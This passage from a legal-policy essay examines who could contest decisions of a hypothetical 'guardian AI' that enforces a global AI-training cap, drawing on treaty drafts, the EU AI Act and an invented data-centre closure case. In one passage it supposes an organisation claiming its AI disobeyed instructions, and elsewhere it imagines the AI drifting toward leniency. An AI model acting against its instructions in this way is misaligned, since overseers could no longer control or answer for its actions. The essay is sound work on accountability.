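Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a similar ban two years earlier. His draft covers only disputes between "two or more States Parties", which would settle them by negotiation or other peaceful means. It leaves creating an enforcement agency to later talks. AI developers would have to report dangers, and whistleblowers would be protected, but neither could contest a decision.

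These drafts are meant to prevent human extinction, and the book's annotators admit they do not know international law well. There is also a reasonable argument for leaving firms out, since each member would enforce the ban largely through its own laws and a firm could often challenge its government in a national court. But that would not help if the refusal came from a foreign inspector, or if an international council switched off the chips from abroad.

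### Complaint rights in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives private parties much wider rights to complain. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, "any natural or legal person" with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the public body that checks whether products follow the rules. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that complainants do not need a specific interest in the matter. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists consumers, companies and public-interest organisations among those who can complain. This right adds to the remedies that people harmed by an AI system already have, according to the European Commission's *Recital 170*.

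Some of these complaints go to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts them in any official EU language but not anonymously. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, extended the Office's authority to AI systems built into very large online platforms. But the Office's exclusive powers do not cover AI used for law enforcement or border management, which resembles a guardian AI more closely than a chatbot does. Complaints about those systems go to other authorities.

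*Article 89* creates a narrower right for downstream providers, which are firms that build AI systems on another company's general-purpose model. They may complain about that company. The article covers any infringement of the Act, but the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts only complaints under Articles 53 to 55, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and, for the most advanced models, systemic risks. The Commission's general tool excludes complaints under these articles. A software firm can therefore complain about the model behind its product, but a patient whose hospital uses the product cannot. According to the European Commission's *Recital 162*, the firm's right is meant to help the AI Office monitor suppliers.

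The EU can let anyone complain under Article 85 because a complaint requires little of the authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a ruling. Both articles also concern those who supply or use AI, and neither offers a way to complain about the AI Office. A person who objects to one of the Office's decisions must go to the EU's courts, where she may fail the *Plaumann* test. The Act also exempts international organisations that use AI in law-enforcement cooperation with the EU, provided they have adequate safeguards for people's rights. The Act is a good model for letting people report a data centre that breaks the rules, but not for letting them contest a guardian AI's decision to close one.

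### An invented case

The case below is invented. The four rules for access and the judgments about them are the author's own, but they draw on how existing courts and complaint bodies have treated similar people.

An international organisation runs a guardian AI that enforces a worldwide limit on AI training. The AI concludes that a data centre in member state A has broken the limit. The organisation's members, including A's government, vote to close the centre, and the AI disables its chips remotely.

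The company that owns the centre insists that the chips were running a lawful weather model. It is registered in A, but its shareholders live in another member state, B. A stateless engineer who ran the centre's cooling system loses her job and with it her permit to live in A. In state C, which never joined the treaty, a private hospital loses the service that analyses its scans.

The treaty could use one of four rules to decide who may complain:

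- *States only*: member governments may complain, as in the three drafts.
- *States and addressees*: the people and firms named in an order may complain too.
- *Anyone directly affected*: a person, firm or state may complain if the order itself causes them serious loss, without a free decision by somebody else in between.
- *Directly affected plus public interest*: an independent official may also complain, without having suffered any loss.

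| Who wants to complain | States only | States and addressees | Anyone directly affected | Directly affected plus public interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Yes, but it voted for the order | Yes, but it voted for the order | Yes, but it voted for the order | Yes, but it voted for the order |
| The company | Only through A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shareholders in B | Only through B, with poor prospects | Only through B, with poor prospects | Only if the company cannot complain | Only if the company cannot complain |
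| The stateless engineer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The hospital in C | No, because C is not a member | No, because C is not a member | Yes | Yes |
| The independent official | No | No | No | Yes |

The shareholders have a weak case under every rule because their loss comes through the company. Under *Barcelona Traction*, the company's claim belongs to A, so B would probably fail if it took up the claim. Even a rule that let everyone directly affected complain should normally leave the case to the company, since reopening the centre would restore the value of the shares. The shareholders would need their own hearing if the company could not file, for instance because A's government had taken control of it.

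Whether the engineer can complain depends on what "directly" means. In the Perrier case, the EU's judges treated possible job losses after a merger as the result of the companies' later decisions. Here, once the AI has disabled the chips, there is nothing left to cool, so the company has no real choice about her job. An accountant the company dismisses six months later to save money would have a weaker claim. The hospital easily meets the test because its service stops when the chips do.

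### Only governments

Governments would most readily accept a rule that let only states bring complaints, and there would be no treaty without their consent. A guardian AI would need the cooperation of the most powerful states, and neither the United States nor China accepts complaints from individuals even at the UN Human Rights Committee.

Sovereignty is also a principled objection to hearing complaints from A's own residents. A's government ratified the treaty and voted for the closure, perhaps with the support of most of its citizens, so hearing those complaints partly overrides a national choice. But A agreed to a limit on training, not to every mistake the AI might make in applying it. If the review body finds that the chips were running a weather model, it is enforcing the treaty as A signed it.

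A government's conflict of interest is harder to overcome. Government A would have to argue that its own vote was wrong. It might also be glad to see the company suffer, or might have traded its vote for another member's support on an unrelated matter. So the only affected party that could file in its own name would be the government that had approved the order.

Other members could perhaps complain about the closure if the treaty let any member enforce duties owed to all, as The Gambia did against Myanmar. But few would risk a quarrel with A and the rest of the majority over one data centre.

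Allowing only governments to complain would not prevent obstruction. A rival of A's could raise a concern about every measure A took, and the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would require a reply to each concern within five days. The draft limits short-notice inspections of suspected sites to 20 a year on any member's territory, but Article XI sets no limit on how many concerns a government can raise. Wealth would still help, since a large data-centre company could lobby A or B as Kodak lobbied the United States. The engineer has no government to lobby, and the hospital's government is outside the treaty.

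### The company as complainant

Letting the addressees of orders bring complaints, as states can, would solve the company's main problem with few drawbacks. The AI has accused the company of breaking the rules and taken away the use of its property, and the company knows better than anyone what its chips were doing. It should not need the support of a government that voted against it. Few orders would have more than a handful of addressees, so the number of complaints should be manageable. States have already accepted similar access for seabed contractors and for people on the UN's al-Qaida list, which weakens the objection based on sovereignty.

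Whoever writes the order also decides who can complain. In the invented case, the AI disables the chips and need not address an order to anybody. If it instead ordered an electricity supplier to cut off the centre, the supplier would get a hearing but the centre's owner would not. To prevent this, the treaty would have to treat the owner of anything the AI closes, seizes or disables as an addressee, even if no order mentions the owner.

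Most addressees would also be fairly rich. According to If Anyone Builds It, 16 H100 chips cost about US$500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. A high threshold sensibly spares ordinary computer users from monitoring, but if only addressees can complain, nearly all private complainants will be organisations that can afford that many chips.

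These organisations would always complain that the AI had been too strict. If its operators adjusted the AI each time they lost a case, almost every adjustment would make it more lenient, because nobody outside government could complain of leniency. After some years, it might hesitate to close anything that belonged to a company with good lawyers. This is speculative, and careful operators could look for the bias themselves, but the Seabed Authority already faces lopsided incentives of this kind.

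### The engineer and the hospital

The best argument for admitting everyone directly affected is that they want different things. The hospital wants the AI to restore the scanning service for two weeks so that it can find another supplier. It has no opinion on whether the company broke the training limit. The company has no reason to request a two-week restoration on the hospital's behalf, and might even prefer the hospital's difficulties to continue, because they strengthen the case for reopening the whole centre.

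Article XII of the draft treaties already requires states to limit the harm that their Protective Actions do to essential services. A similar duty for a guardian AI would be of little use to a hospital in C if only member governments could invoke it.

Some members will object that C refused the treaty's obligations and should not benefit from its remedies. They have a point if C shelters companies that train forbidden models. But the AI's decisions affect people in C even though C has not joined, and the hospital does not control C's foreign policy. The EU's judges did not demand reciprocity from Venezuela either.

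The number of complainants is a more serious problem. A big data centre may have thousands of customers, and a state hostile to the AI could encourage all of them to file. A firm that expected a closure order could also create complainants, for example by selling a cheap subscription to a friendly charity, which would then be "directly affected". A review body could disregard any connection a complainant acquired after the dispute became foreseeable, much as the arbitrators did with Philip Morris's Hong Kong subsidiary.

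The review body could hear customers with the same grievance as a group and require people who file abusive complaints to pay costs. Most importantly, a complaint should not automatically suspend the guardian AI's order. Otherwise, a company hiding a dangerous training run could keep it going by getting one customer after another to file.

Even if the company and the engineer both had the right to complain, the company could use it more easily. It could pay for lawyers and technical experts, and perhaps for a hundred of its customers to file as well, while the engineer might have only her dismissal letter and a deadline to leave the country. Unless the review body were as easy to approach as the UN Ombudsperson, wider access would mostly benefit companies that can already complain under an addressee rule.

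### A complainant with no loss of her own

Even a generous test of direct effect would leave some mistakes unchallenged. Suppose the AI closes the centre in A but ignores a larger one in a powerful member state, where another company is training a forbidden model. Everyone bears a little of the risk, but nobody can point to a particular loss. The company in A could complain of unequal treatment, but it wants to reopen its own centre rather than close the other one. In sport, the World Anti-Doping Agency's independent right of appeal covers this kind of case. A guardian AI's treaty could give a similar right to an independent official.

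The official could also act for people who are afraid to file. The engineer, for example, might worry that A would deport her sooner if she complained. She should normally have to consent before anyone acts for her, but the official could act without consent when victims are in hiding or can't be reached.

An alternative would be to let any association complain, as Article 85 of the AI Act does. That works for the AI Act because an authority can record a weak complaint and take no further action, whereas a review body would have to decide every case. A rival state could also pay associations to contest each of the AI's decisions. A single official would be harder to use in this way and could combine similar complaints.

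The official might be too cautious, however, particularly if member governments appointed her and could refuse her a second term. A guardian AI's official would need a single fixed term and a budget that the organisation could not cut, to avoid the UN Ombudsperson's insecure contract and shortage of money. She should also have to publish her reasons when she rejected an association's request to act. This would make excessive caution easier to see, though she might still be too cautious.

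The sovereignty objection is strongest here because the official could reopen a matter that every government and every injured person wanted to keep closed. For example, A might have agreed to close it in return for compensation for the company and a new job for the engineer. The treaty could reduce this danger by letting her file only when the people affected could not reasonably do so, or when she believed the AI had been too lenient. It should also confine her to arguing that the AI had exceeded its mandate or failed to carry it out, and leave governments to decide whether the world needs a different limit on training.

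If she complained that the AI should have closed the larger centre, that centre's owner would need a hearing too. Otherwise, the review body could shut down a business at the request of someone with nothing at stake, without hearing from its owner.

With these limits, adding an independent official seems the best of the four options, because someone could then contest both a wrongful closure and a wrongful failure to act. If governments would not make the official independent, admitting only those directly affected would be better, because an official who never challenged a powerful member could make the AI's decisions look more thoroughly checked than they were.

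### Against whom?

A broad rule on who may complain is useless to the hospital if it has nobody to complain about. The AI would be a poor respondent. AI systems generally have no legal personality, so the AI could not owe compensation, and its operators would have to carry out any order to correct it. The AI's developer could reply that it had supplied a tool and had no say over the closure. State A and the other members could cite *Boivin* to argue that the organisation is legally separate from them, and *Behrami* to resist any review of their votes.

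Complainants have often got round such defences by suing the state whose officials carried out the measure, as Nada did with Switzerland. People have found that state the easiest respondent to sue. Disabling the chips remotely may well be quicker and safer than sending in the police, but it makes such a suit much harder because no official in A touches the data centre.

The organisation that runs the AI is probably the right respondent. It can restore the hospital's service, correct the AI and pay compensation. The hospital would not have to find out whether the mistake lay in the software, the data or the members' vote. The treaty should make the organisation answerable for everything the AI does, including acts that no human approved. Otherwise, the organisation could argue that the AI had disobeyed its instructions and that the closure was not its own act.

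Existing law only partly answers that argument. Under the International Law Commission's 2011 articles, an organisation is responsible for what its agents do in an official capacity, even when they exceed their authority. An agent can be a "person or entity" through which the organisation acts, so an AI might qualify, but nobody has tested this.

A complaint should sometimes have two respondents. If A's police had sealed the building on the AI's orders, the company should be able to name both A and the organisation, as the draft agreement on the EU's accession to the European Convention would allow in similar cases. The review body could then decide who was responsible for what, and the company would not lose because it had named the wrong respondent.

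### Immunity before the first case

The treaty would also have to settle the organisation's immunity in advance, because after a disastrous closure it would have good reason to refuse to waive that immunity, as the UN refused over cholera in Haiti. A sensible compromise would keep the organisation immune in national courts but require it to answer complaints before the review body and obey the rulings. Judges in A could not then seize the organisation's computers or order the AI to stop enforcing the limit, but the hospital could still complain to the review body. The International Law Commission's 2026 draft guidelines would allow this arrangement.

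The review body, not the organisation, should make the final decision on which complaints it can hear. The treaty should also prevent the organisation from narrowing access during a case, as UNMIK did. If a state withdraws, its residents should keep their right to complain for as long as the AI can still act against them.

The review body might also never operate in practice, like the claims commission for Haiti. The treaty could therefore provide that the organisation loses its immunity in national courts if the review body cannot take cases for, say, six months. French judges applied similar reasoning to the African Development Bank.

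This would give most governments a reason to keep the review body staffed, but it might tempt a government that wanted to disable the AI. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which left it with too few members to hear new cases from December 2019. A hostile member could do the same to the review body and then try to disable the AI through its own courts. Naming a standby tribunal in the treaty would be safer, provided that no single member could block appointments to that tribunal too.
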